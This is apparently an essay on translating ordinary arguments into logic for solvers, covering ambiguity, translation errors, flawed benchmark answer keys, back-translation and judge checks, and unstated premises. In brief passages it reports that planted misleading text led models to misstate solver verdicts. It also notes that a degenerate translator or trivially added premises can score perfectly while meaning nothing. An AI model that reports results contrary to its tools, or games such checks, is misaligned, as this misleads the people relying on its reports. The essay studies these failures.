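Baumgartner and Lampert's own criterion is stricter, requiring the formula to match the sentence's truth conditions in every structure, including one where Cameron is a mother but not a woman. No coherent situation corresponds to that structure, so "mother" and "woman" may not be separate, unanalyzed predicates in the same argument. But the translator need only capture the logical connections between the statements in the text, so "There is a mother" can remain a single letter if the only other statement is that somebody loves Labhaoise. Baumgartner and Lampert concede that far fewer sentences can be formalized under their criterion than people usually assume.

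### Judging formulas by the inferences they are meant to test

All these criteria rely on someone's judgment of which arguments are correct, which is what the formulas were meant to test. If the only reason for choosing Davidson's formula is that it makes the argument about quiet deletion valid, a solver's result that the argument is valid adds no evidence for its validity. The testing is also circular because checking a premise's formula against an inference requires a formula for the conclusion, which needs testing too.

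Brun, Peregrin and Svoboda reply by appealing to reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. The analyst provisionally accepts some formulas and some judgments about clear arguments, tests them against each other, and revises whichever is less secure. Brun (2014) applied the method to the opening of a dialogue by the medieval philosopher Anselm, where interpreting the text and formalizing it repeatedly affected each other.

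This circularity does less harm if the clear arguments that support a formula are different from the argument in dispute. Suppose a log shows that the agent deleted a file quietly and that it deleted the same file at noon. It doesn't follow that there was a quiet deletion at noon, since somebody may have restored the file between two deletions. Davidson's analysis blocks this inference because it allows the quiet deletion and the noon deletion to be different events. A translation that made "quiet" and "at noon" properties of the agent would allow the inference. Once simple cases like this have settled how to translate adverbs, the same method can be used to test a long argument that nobody can judge by eye.

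Baumgartner and Lampert reject this reply because it turns the criteria into rules of thumb: "Criteria are no criteria if they are open for discussion." They conclude that formalization can make an ordinary argument's structure clear but cannot prove the argument valid or invalid in a strong sense. That seems too pessimistic about practice, where a fallible rule is still useful if somebody has tested it on other cases. But their objection applies to a translator, human or machine, who invents predicates while looking at the argument to be tested. It applies less to ARc's rule model, because people can vet the vocabulary before there is any answer to test.

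### Can a formula show that an argument is invalid?

In 1975 the philosopher Gerald Massey argued that logicians can prove ordinary arguments valid but can almost never prove them invalid. James Oliver had made much of the case in 1967. Botting (2014), in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, and Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, both reconstruct the reasoning, which comes down to this:

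1. An argument is valid if it has at least one valid form.
2. One faithful translation into a valid form therefore shows that the argument is valid, and the search can stop.
3. An argument is formally invalid only if none of its forms is valid.
4. A valid argument can also have invalid forms.
5. Nobody can know that they have examined every form, because a more detailed translation may exist and logicians keep devising new systems.
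6. Finding an invalid form therefore never shows that an argument is invalid.

For the fourth premise, Oliver gave the example "If something is red, everything is red. Everything is red. Therefore, something is red." This affirms the consequent, as the faulty argument about Leeds does, but its conclusion follows from "Everything is red" alone. Davidson's work illustrates the fifth premise. "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" was always a good argument, but Massey held that its formal validity was in question until Davidson found a suitable form.

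Massey allowed one exception, which is that an argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid whatever its form.

Ermanno Bencivenga objected that proofs of validity are less secure than Massey supposed, because they depend on a translation that somebody has to accept as faithful, as in the example of the doctors and the 200 kilograms. Thomas McKay argued that an invalid form does count against an argument if the form captures every detail likely to matter. Botting replies that a proof of validity itself shows that the form has enough detail, while an invalid form offers no such confirmation.

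Some argument forms guarantee invalidity. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, gives the example "p or not p, therefore q and not q", whose premise is always true and whose conclusion is always false. He adds that the form "Most xs are ys, so this x is a y" makes its normal instances invalid because the conclusion is only probable. Botting accepts the first example but notes that common fallacies don't have that form.

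Botting's own solution is to treat an invalid form as evidence that the argument is invalid. If "Roses are red, so Einstein was a genius" becomes "p, so q", it is hard to think of any detail the translation missed, so the evidence is strong. "Roses are red and Einstein was a genius, so Einstein was a genius" can also become "p, so q", but the evidence is weak, and the valid form "p and q, so q" overrides it.

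A solver often supplies a counterexample, which is better evidence of invalidity than an invalid form because a reader can turn it back into English and judge whether it is possible. Ana and Ben could find different flaws, which would make the premise true, on the any-flaw reading, and the conclusion false. The argument is therefore invalid on that reading, whatever other forms it has. An agent cannot delete a file quietly without deleting it, so a counterexample in which one does exposes a fault in the translation. Deciding what is possible still takes judgment, but it is usually easier than deciding whether a formula has enough detail.

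### Checking every reading

Massey's rule that one valid form is enough applies to translations of a single meaning at different levels of detail, not to translations of different meanings. The same-flaw formula makes the editor's argument valid, but that doesn't help if the editor meant the any-flaw reading. For an ambiguous argument, the practical answer is to check each reading separately and report whether the argument is valid on all, some or none of them.

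Suppose the editor concludes instead, "So there are some flaws that every reviewer found." Now the premise has two readings and "some flaws" has two, giving four versions:

| Premise | "Some flaws" means at least one | "Some flaws" means at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flaw reading | Invalid | Invalid |
| Same-flaw reading | Valid | Invalid |

The report would be "valid on some readings", with the one combination that works.

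An argument with k two-way ambiguities has up to 2ᵏ formal versions, which is 1,024 for ten ambiguities and more than a million for twenty. The real number may be smaller, since some versions are equivalent and the context may rule out others.

A checker can sometimes avoid testing every reading. The same-flaw reading implies the any-flaw reading, so it is stronger, just as "at least two" is stronger than "at least one". An argument that is valid with its weakest premises and strongest conclusion is valid on every reading, and one that is invalid with its strongest premises and weakest conclusion is invalid on every reading. Here the first combination is invalid and the second is valid, so two runs show that the verdict depends on the reading. The shortcut works only when the readings differ in strength. It doesn't apply to "The agent deleted the file with the script", which may mean that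 the agent used the script or that the file contained it, because neither reading implies the other.

Finding a sentence's possible readings is harder. ARc compares independent translations, while *MARCH* (2025), a study of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, asks language models directly. One of its prompts lists 18 types of ambiguity, including those involving scope and the word "or", and asks which of them a question contains. Another tells the model that the question is ambiguous and asks for at least two rewordings, each with a different structure. This second prompt is useful once someone has established that the question is ambiguous, but a model that must produce two versions may invent an ambiguity.

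*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a grammar-based parser to translate requirements into a logic for quantities that change over time. The program keeps several high-scoring analyses of each sentence instead of only the best, and converts each into a formula. It then merges equivalent formulas and adds their scores, giving the user a short list of distinct readings.

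Grammar also permits readings that people rarely intend. Clark and Katz found 42 cases in which their checker, which takes its admissible readings from a grammar of English, accepted a formula that differed from the benchmark's. All involved sentences of the form "As are not B". For example, the grammar allows "Cats are not reptiles" to mean "Not every cat is a reptile", which would be true even if some cats were reptiles. They acknowledge that people normally take such sentences to mean that no A is B. If both readings had equal weight, the argument "Cats are not reptiles, Tom is a cat, so Tom is not a reptile" would be valid on only one of them. A checker therefore needs a way to rank readings, or an author who can say which one was meant and reword the sentence.

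## How often is the translation wrong, and can the errors be caught?

A translator can get a sentence wrong even when the sentence has only one plausible reading. If "Cities that expand their bus networks see car traffic fall" is about every city, its formula is ∀x (Expanded(x) → Falls(x)). The table lists seven wrong formulas. The last two columns give the solver's verdicts on two arguments about Leeds when each wrong formula replaces the first premise. With the correct formula, argument A (Leeds has expanded its network, so traffic will fall there) is valid, and argument B (traffic is falling in Leeds, so it must have expanded its network) is invalid.

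| Error | Formula | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀x (Expanded(x) ∧ Falls(x)) | Every city has expanded its network and has falling traffic | Valid | Valid (wrong) |
| Wrong direction | ∀x (Falls(x) → Expanded(x)) | Every city with falling traffic has expanded its network | Invalid (wrong) | Valid (wrong) |
| Wrong negation | ∀x (Expanded(x) → ¬Falls(x)) | Traffic falls in no city that expands its network | Invalid (wrong) | Invalid |
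| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Expanded(x) → Falls(x)) | At least one city has falling traffic or has not expanded its network | Invalid (wrong) | Invalid |
| Wrong scope | ∀x Expanded(x) → ∀x Falls(x) | If every city expands its network, traffic falls everywhere | Invalid (wrong) | Invalid |
| Wrong predicate | ∀x (Expanded(x) → CleanerAir(x)) | Every city that expands its network gets cleaner air | Invalid (wrong) | Invalid |
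| Dropped content | ∀x Falls(x) | Traffic falls in every city | Valid | Invalid |

A translation that drops the condition about buses still gives the right verdict on both arguments, so testing the translator on only these two would miss the error.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists most of these errors, along with wrong names and swapped arguments, such as Overtook(leeds, york) for "York overtook Leeds". Part of the list comes from a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by human students. When translating several sentences, a model can also omit a premise or invent one.

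Another error is using one symbol in two senses, which can be impossible to see in any single formula. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. In its system, GAAR, a language model rewrites an argument as explicit premises and a conclusion and translates these into formulas, which a solver checks. One argument was that since we allow contraception, we should also allow abortion. The first translation used L(x) for both "we allow x" and "we should allow x". This removed the step from what is allowed to what should be allowed, and the solver reported a valid argument. A language model acting as judge then flagged that the conclusion was no longer clearly about what we should do. The second translation used separate predicates and added an explicit premise connecting them.

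Omitted content may be the most common error. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors in a set of failed translations of technical requirements. Omitted phrases were the most common, with 32, followed by badly formed propositions, with 29. Only two were syntax errors, which a solver reports by itself.

For the rest, researchers often rely on whether the final answer is right, as *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges, but a right answer is weak evidence that the translation is correct. *LOGICPO* (2025) describes a manual check of translations that had led to the correct answer "True". The check found partly wrong formulas for "either … or" sentences. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives an extreme case in mathematics, where a translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and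 every invalid step into 0 = 1 would always get the right verdict, though its formulas would have nothing to do with the text.

### Errors in the answer keys

A safer test compares a model's formula with a reference formula that somebody has already checked. However, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, the audit by Brunello and colleagues, found that many reference formulas are wrong. Two reviewers trained in logic examined all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set. They also examined 100 entries from MALLS, which GPT-4 generated, all from a portion its creators had declared human-checked. Each reviewer checked half of the entries and then the other's half, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

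| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – malformed | 29 | 3 |
| – well-formed but with the wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

Some of the mistakes are simple. MALLS has the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula means that relaxing vacations include these things, which reverses the implication. In FOLIO, the formula for a story about a club misspells one member's name, Bonnie, as "bonne", which a solver treats as a different individual. The same story mentions people who wish to further their "academic careers and educational opportunities", but the formula leaves out the educational opportunities.

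The reviewers did not count unusual but consistent conventions as errors, such as using a name for school events in general. They also reviewed 213 student answers to logic exercises, which an automatic tool had already validated, and found no wrong formulas. This suggests that excessive strictness did not cause the high error rates. But the work requires judgment. Before discussion, the two reviewers disagreed about whether the original formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries.

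Each FOLIO conclusion also has a label stating whether it is true, false or unknown given the story. When Brunello and colleagues ran the original formulas through a solver, its answer differed from the label 18% of the time. Wrong formulas caused most of these mismatches, and in about 2% of cases the label depended on background knowledge that the text did not state. Some labels were also wrong, and the reviewers corrected 17 of 202.

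Wrong reference formulas make good translators score lower than they should. Brunello and colleagues gave three models every sentence or story, along with the vocabulary to use. They counted a formula as correct if a solver proved it equivalent to the reference.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
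| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Part of the gain may come from the vocabulary, because the corrected test also supplied corrected predicates and names. Scoring against a single reference formula also penalizes a model that chooses another reasonable reading. On the unambiguous entries, Gemma scored 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

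### Why another study reports 99%

Ryu and colleagues had a human expert check 209 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's translations, and 207 were correct (99.0%). This doesn't conflict with Gemma's 74.2%, because the two tests measured different things.

The main difference is that Claude was translating arguments that GAAR had already rewritten as lists of explicit premises, rather than ordinary prose. One example is the premise that if contraception and abortion are alike in the relevant way and we allow the first, we should allow the second. This is already almost a formula. The model made the hard decisions about what the writer meant when it rewrote the argument, and the 99.0% does not cover those decisions.

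The scoring was different too, because the expert judged whether each of Claude's translations was correct, using predicates and a key that Claude wrote itself, while Gemma had to match one reference formula in a fixed vocabulary. Some of the sampled translations came from the last round of GAAR's revisions, after a solver and a judge had rejected earlier attempts. Checking one translation at a time can also miss a symbol used in two senses. In the contraception example, "we allow contraception" and "we should allow abortion" both match a key that reads "we allow/should allow x".

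A strong model can translate clear, explicit sentences very accurately, but the 99.0% does not measure how often language models correctly formalize arguments.

### Errors add up

One wrong formula can spoil the check of a whole argument. If a translator gets 83% of sentences right and its errors are independent, the chance of translating all six sentences of an argument correctly is 0.83⁶, or about 33%. At 99% per sentence, the chance is 94% for six sentences and 82% for twenty.

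This also helps explain why FOLIO's error rate is so high. Its 275 entries consist of 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories that average about six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. Brunello and colleagues calculate that if every wrong story contains one wrong sentence, about 82% of the sentences are right. This is close to the roughly 80% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored on single sentences in an earlier paper by the same group, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025).

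One wrong sentence per story is the most favorable assumption, though. If errors were independent and equally likely in every sentence, 117 wrong entries would mean that only about 73% of the sentences are right. But errors probably cluster, because some texts are harder than others and a translator that picks a bad predicate tends to reuse it. Clustering would leave more arguments free of errors than if errors were independent.

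A checker can reject good reasoning because of its own translation errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested a system that uses a theorem prover to check each step of a language model's reasoning, and most of the system's misjudgments came from such errors. In one case, a single mistranslated step led the system to misclassify the whole chain.

### Translating the formulas back

Nobody has a reference formula for a new argument, so checks have to work without one. One method is to translate the generated formula back into English, translate that English into a second formula, and have a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent.

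Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting, fishing and wildlife rules from Texas statutes. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and every translation used a vocabulary they prepared in advance. Each step was a separate call to the model, so the call that produced the second formula received only the English from the previous step.

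The two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the statute. When they were not, a language model read the original rule, both formulas and the English in between, and identified the first step that had gone wrong. The system then redid that step and the later ones, up to three times. When one model did every step, this raised the share of equivalent formulas to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly, identifying the first step as the source in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. When Claude made the diagnoses for GPT-5.2's translations, the share of equivalent formulas rose to 91% on the traffic rules and 95% on the wildlife rules.

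Passing this test is some evidence that a formula is faithful, but it is hard to say how much. Amrollahi and colleagues used a smaller language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all their experiments combined, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. They note that this model is unreliable on legal text. One of them also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing whether each had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed, and the rest had minor faults. With so few formulas, this difference could easily be due to chance.

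The eight faithful formulas also show that a correct formula can fail the test because of a mistake in translating it back or in writing the second formula. Agreement between the formulas is therefore not strictly necessary for faithfulness, although Amrollahi and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient". Claude attributed more than half of the failures it diagnosed to the third step, writing the second formula.

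A more serious problem is that the back-translation starts from the first formula, not the original sentence. Suppose the first translation drops the condition about buses and produces ∀x Falls(x). An accurate back-translation is "Car traffic falls in every city", and an accurate second translation is ∀x Falls(x) again, so the formulas match. As Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, the test cannot detect content missing from both formulas.

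Anyone comparing the back-translation with the original would spot this omission immediately. Having a model make the comparison is less reliable. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) tested several automatic comparisons on statements about what a program should do. The best one, which translated the formula back and took context into account, scored 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring formulas directly, without a back-translation, scored 0.62.

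The English can also be misleading. *FOL2NS* (2026) tested a model that turns formulas into sentences and found that nearly all of its output was grammatical and read smoothly, but fewer than half of the sentences for complex formulas fully preserved the logical structure. A reader could approve a fluent sentence without knowing that it misdescribes the formula. Fixed templates, such as those in Amazon's checker, avoid this problem but produce awkward English.

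### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can also compare a formula directly with the original text, but how well this works depends heavily on the task. When Ryu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two reconstructions of an argument was more faithful, a human expert agreed with its choice 89.5% of the time, though a model can choose the better version without finding every fault in either.

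*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match each phrase of an informal statement with the corresponding part of its formalization and label each match as faithful or not. The benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 matches labeled in advance. GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 47.8%. It found every defect in only 4.5% of the items that had two or more.

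Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 20 out of 100 formulas are wrong and a judge approves two of the wrong ones. If a second judge also approves a tenth of wrong formulas, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, an average of 0.2 wrong formulas will get past both. If it makes the same mistakes as the first judge, both wrong formulas will get through. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) prove a related result in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* for systems that check a series of attempts at a translation. An added check's false-positive and false-negative rates limit how much it can change the share of formulas that pass but are wrong.

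Agreement among several translators has the same weakness. Suppose someone writes "Cities that expand their bus networks see car traffic fall" and means most cities. Every model may write ∀x (Expanded(x) → Falls(x)), because this is the standard way to translate such sentences. The back-translation will be "Every city that expands its bus network sees car traffic fall", and translating that into logic will give the same formula. A model judge that reads the original sentence the same way will approve the formula. It will pass all these automatic checks even though it is stronger than the writer's claim.

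### Reviewing the suspicious formulas first

Brunello and colleagues use a model's judgment to decide the order in which people review formulas. The model marks each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposes a replacement for any it doesn't mark correct. People review malformed replies first, then the formulas marked uncertain, incorrect and correct, in that order.

This works because Gemma rejects only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. In a simulation, people had to review about 20% of the FOLIO formulas to bring the share of correct ones to 90%, compared with 76% if they reviewed in random order. For MALLS, they had to review about 5%, compared with 76% in random order. Gemma approved around half of the formulas in each set, and more than 97% of those were correct.

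Unlike real reviewers, the simulated ones never made mistakes. The system can also add errors by replacing a good formula with a bad one. When Brunello and colleagues applied it to the student answers, all of which were correct, up to 5% became wrong. They recommend testing the model on a small sample before using it on a new kind of text. The errors most likely to go uncaught are those the model makes too, because it approves those formulas and people review them last or not at all.

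### Testing formulas on small situations

Another check is to test whether a formula gives the right answer in particular situations. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) does this for descriptions of what programs should do, using test cases that a correct formalization should accept or reject. The paper describes the method as an approximation, because passing the tests is good evidence only if they cover the boundary cases.

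For the bus sentence, a single city gives four situations, because it may or may not have expanded its network and its traffic may or may not be falling. The right formula is false only if the city has expanded its network and its traffic is not falling. Checking all four situations catches the formulas with the wrong connective, direction or negation, and the one that drops the condition. It doesn't catch the wrong quantifier or the wrong scope, because "all" and "some" are equivalent when there is only one city. Catching these errors takes a second city. If Leeds has expanded its network but its traffic is not falling, and York has not expanded its network, the right formula is false but both wrong ones are true.

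People who can't read formulas can still say whether a sentence is true in a small imaginary situation, so the original writer can do this check. For example, we could ask the writer whether the claim is true if ten cities expanded their networks and traffic fell in nine of them. If the writer says yes, the formula with "for all" is wrong. A test set written by the translating model is less useful, because a model that misreads the sentence as a claim about every city will also get the expected answer wrong.

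### Turning the verdict back into prose

The explanation a user reads can be wrong even when the formula is faithful and the verdict is correct. A solver's proof covers the formula and the verdict, but not the language model's report of them. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls this last step narration.

In a refutation test, "unsatisfiable" means that the argument is valid, and "satisfiable" means that there is a counterexample. A narrator that confuses the two terms reports the opposite of what the solver found.

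Huang and Deng verified the verdicts on a set of small formulas, then tested whether five open models reported them correctly. With neutral wording, four models always reported the right conclusion, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. But when the verdict appeared beside planted misleading text, the models gave the wrong conclusion 61% of the time. In many of these cases the model quoted the verdict correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion, so a program that compared only the quoted verdict with the solver's would have missed the error. Warning the models in advance reduced the error rate to 14%. The study did not include the most capable commercial models.

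Their solution is to remove the model from this step. Each yes-or-no verdict can have its own fixed sentence, such as "The conclusion follows from these formulas" or "The conclusion does not follow from these formulas". The wording should mention the formulas, because "The argument is valid" makes a claim about the original text that the solver hasn't checked. This doesn't help with longer explanations, such as descriptions of counterexamples, where the model still has to turn formulas into English.

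### Where a person has to read the formulas

A program small enough for people to inspect can recheck a solver's proof, so no further program is needed to check the checker. But every automatic check of a translation described here relies on a model, or on a person's earlier judgment, for what the original words mean. If another model is added as a check, it may also misunderstand them.

In practice, the series ends with a person deciding what a sentence means, as a company can for its own policy. An essayist can say whether "cities" means all cities or most. When a language model wrote the argument, there may be no person to ask. The reader can ask the model to clarify, but its reply also needs translating. The reader then has to choose the claim they are willing to rely on and reword the sentence to match.

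That person can skip the proof, but they should read the conclusion, the key to the symbols and every premise that the proof uses. A solver can help identify those premises. In the contraception example, GAAR's solver removed a premise about the morning-after pill because the conclusion followed without it. If the proof fails, the reader needs to check all the premises, because the missing step may be in a formula that the translator got wrong.

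If there are too many formulas to read, people should start with those that the automatic checks flag and then read a random sample of those the checks approve. If a sample of 30 contains no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the approved formulas are wrong. Reviewing only the flagged formulas gives no estimate of how many errors the checks missed.

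## What happens to premises the author left unstated?

Even a faithful formalization can fail a solver's test, because writers leave out premises that they expect readers to supply. Consider this sentence:

> The chatbot's data are two years old, so its price quote is unreliable.

Most readers would accept the argument that the quotes are unreliable because the data is old, but it states no premise linking the two. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme.

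Let q be the quote. Price(x) means that x is a price quote, Old(x) that x rests on two-year-old data, and Unreliable(x) that x is unreliable. The premises are Price(q) and Old(q), and the conclusion is Unreliable(q). The solver adds ¬Unreliable(q) to the premises and checks whether all three formulas can be true together. They can, for example if the seller has not changed the price in two years, so the solver reports that the conclusion does not follow.

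The translation has already added one unstated premise. The original sentence gives only the age of the chatbot's data, but Old(q) means that the quote is based on those data. If the chatbot looked up today's price on the seller's website, the quote could be up to date even though the data are old.

Most everyday arguments leave premises unstated, and one missing premise is enough for a proof to fail, so a strict solver rejects most of them. In 3,175 arguments that Ryu and colleagues reconstructed, an average of 41% of the premises were unstated. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) describes systems that pair a language model with a purely deductive solver as mostly of theoretical interest so far, because nobody can list every background fact that a realistic problem needs.

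A language model acting as judge tends to make the opposite mistake. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof in which a model derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" but left out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The paper attributes this to the judges supplying the missing rule themselves.

### Three premises that fill the gap

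Each of these premises makes the argument about the price quote valid.

| Added premise | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting conditional | (Price(q) ∧ Old(q)) → Unreliable(q) | If this is a price quote that rests on two-year-old data, it is unreliable |
| Narrow generalization | ∀x ((Price(x) ∧ Old(x)) → Unreliable(x)) | Every price quote that rests on two-year-old data is unreliable |
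| Broad generalization | ∀x (Old(x) → Unreliable(x)) | Everything that rests on two-year-old data is unreliable |

The broad generalization is false, since a chatbot with two-year-old data can still give the right date for the Battle of Hastings. The narrow one is more plausible, but it fails for a price fixed by a five-year contract. Neither counterexample affects the connecting conditional, which covers only one quote.

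The solver returns the same verdict for all three premises. It can prove that the broad generalization implies the narrow one, which implies the connecting conditional. But it has no information about how quickly prices change, so it cannot determine which premise is true or which one the author meant.

### Choosing a premise

People who reconstruct arguments can choose a missing premise in several ways. They can follow the principle of charity and pick the premise that makes the argument as good as possible, or follow the principle of fidelity and pick the one the author had in mind. They can also add the weakest premise that is sufficient, so that the reconstruction doesn't commit the author to more than the argument needs.

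Charity and fidelity conflict when the author reasons badly. Suppose the text continues, "I wouldn't trust what it says about the Romans either." The author now seems to believe the broad generalization, though the narrow one is still the more charitable reading. Someone deciding whether to rely on the quote should consider the best version of the argument, but judging how well the author reasons requires the version the author actually used.

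Being faithful to the author can also conflict with making the argument valid. The author may believe only that most prices change within two years, which is true of many goods but leaves the argument invalid. People disagree about whether a checker should insist on a valid reconstruction in such cases.

The weakest premise that makes an argument valid is always the conditional "if P, then C", where P is the stated premises joined by "and" and C is the conclusion. If adding a premise A makes the argument valid, then no structure makes P and A true and C false. So "if P, then C" is true in every structure where A is true, which means that A implies it. This holds for any argument, however bad. For example, "The chatbot's logo is blue, so its price quote is unreliable" becomes valid with the added premise that if the logo is blue, the quote is unreliable.

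The connecting conditional (if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion) is the safest premise to attribute to an author but the least helpful to a reader. If the stated premises are true, the conditional is true exactly when the conclusion is, so a reader who accepts those premises but doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt the conditional. A generalization is riskier to attribute, but a reader can test it on other cases, for example by comparing some two-year-old quotes with current prices.

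### How GAAR reconstructs an argument

GAAR, the system that Ryu and colleagues used on the contraception argument, adds unstated premises automatically. It works in six stages:

1. A language model looks for fallacies. If it finds a formal one, such as affirming the consequent, GAAR keeps the argument invalid and skips the solver's test.
2. The model rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises that the author did not state.
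3. The model translates the list into formulas and writes a key to the symbols.
4. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model returns to stage 2. If it does, the solver deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.
5. The model translates the remaining formulas back into English.
6. A model acting as judge checks whether this version is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the model returns to stage 2 with the judge's comments.

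A wrong answer in stage 1 could keep the loop going forever, so GAAR lets the model revise that answer after a set number of rounds.

The judge's criteria mostly check whether a premise matches what the author meant. For example, if the author meant that one medicine reduces cold symptoms, "All medicines reduce cold symptoms" would fail the accuracy criterion. The third criterion excludes unnecessary premises, but it doesn't favor weaker premises over stronger ones.

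In the contraception example, the first attempt added two general premises. One was that preventing the development of a potential human being is the morally relevant property. The other was that if two practices share this property and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge rejected them as too general because they also cover abstinence and celibacy, which the author was clearly not discussing. Almost everyone already allows celibacy, so the judge was objecting that the premises misrepresented the author's argument, not that they were implausible.

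The second attempt adds two premises. The first is that if contraception and abortion both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar. The second is that if they are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. Together these premises imply the connecting conditional. The judge accepted this version, although it no longer contains a general principle that a reader could test on a third practice.

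### What a validity score of 100% means

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR, an earlier engine built for peer reviews of AI papers, and with language models that they only prompted to reconstruct an argument. A solver tested whether each reconstruction was valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original text. The last column shows how often it preferred the other system's version to GAAR's, excluding ties.

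| System | Valid | Preferred to GAAR's version |
|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 39.2% | 32.1% |

GAAR scores 100% on validity because the program sends back any reconstruction that fails the solver's test for rewriting, unless it has detected a formal fallacy. AAR also scores 100%, yet the judge preferred GAAR's version nearly four times out of five, so a valid reconstruction can still misrepresent the text. Against GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, GAAR won only 51.2% of the comparisons. The judge may also have favored GAAR, since GAAR ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stopped revising only when a judge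 accepted the result.

GAAR can always make an argument valid because Ryu and colleagues allow the connecting conditional as an added premise. They use this conditional for arguments whose conclusions are not meant to follow with certainty, such as generalizations from examples. "Every swan anyone has seen is white, so all swans are white" becomes valid with the premise "If every swan anyone has seen is white, then all swans are white." Their templates for analogies and inferences to the best explanation work the same way.

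With this option available, validity no longer separates good arguments from bad ones, because every weakness in the reasoning can become a doubtful premise. In stage 1, GAAR had flagged the contraception argument for false equivalence (treating unlike things as alike). The final version is valid, so a reader who looks only at the verdict would miss the alleged fallacy, which remains in the premise that preventing the development of a potential human being makes the two practices relevantly similar.

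The reconstruction is still useful as a list of what someone must believe to accept the argument. The solver confirms that the listed premises entail the conclusion and removes any that aren't needed. A program that produces such a list should mark the premises it added, because the author never defended them.

The 41% average for unstated premises also depends on how GAAR divides an argument into premises. The share was 52% for entries in a 2010 debate handbook and 38% for arguments that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 wrote. Ryu and colleagues conclude that language models argue more directly than people, but length may explain much of the difference. The handbook entries average 84 words and the models' arguments 333. In *New York Times* debate pieces, which average 398 words, the share was 42%.

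### Do generated premises help a solver?

Feng and Hunter (*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, 2026) tested whether a solver recognizes more good arguments when a language model supplies the missing premises. Their example is "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella", which becomes valid with the added premise "If the weather report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella".

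DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one, two or three short statements leading from a given premise to a given claim. A parser then turned each sentence into an abstract meaning representation, a graph showing who did what to whom, and another program turned the graph into a formula. A SAT solver, which handles formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", tested whether the claim followed.

Sentences rarely share the same wording, so the program also treats two parts of formulas as equivalent if their wording is similar enough. For example, "tiger walk" and "tiger move" have a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6, so "A tiger is moving" follows from "A tiger is walking in the cage". But similarity works in both directions, so "A tiger is walking" would also follow from "A tiger is moving", though the tiger might be swimming.

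The table shows how often the solver found that the claim followed, for 250 items from each of two public benchmarks. The claim should follow in all of these items. ANLI items are short stories with a missing event, and ARCT items are arguments with a missing premise.

| Added premises | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The benchmark's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
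| Two generated statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

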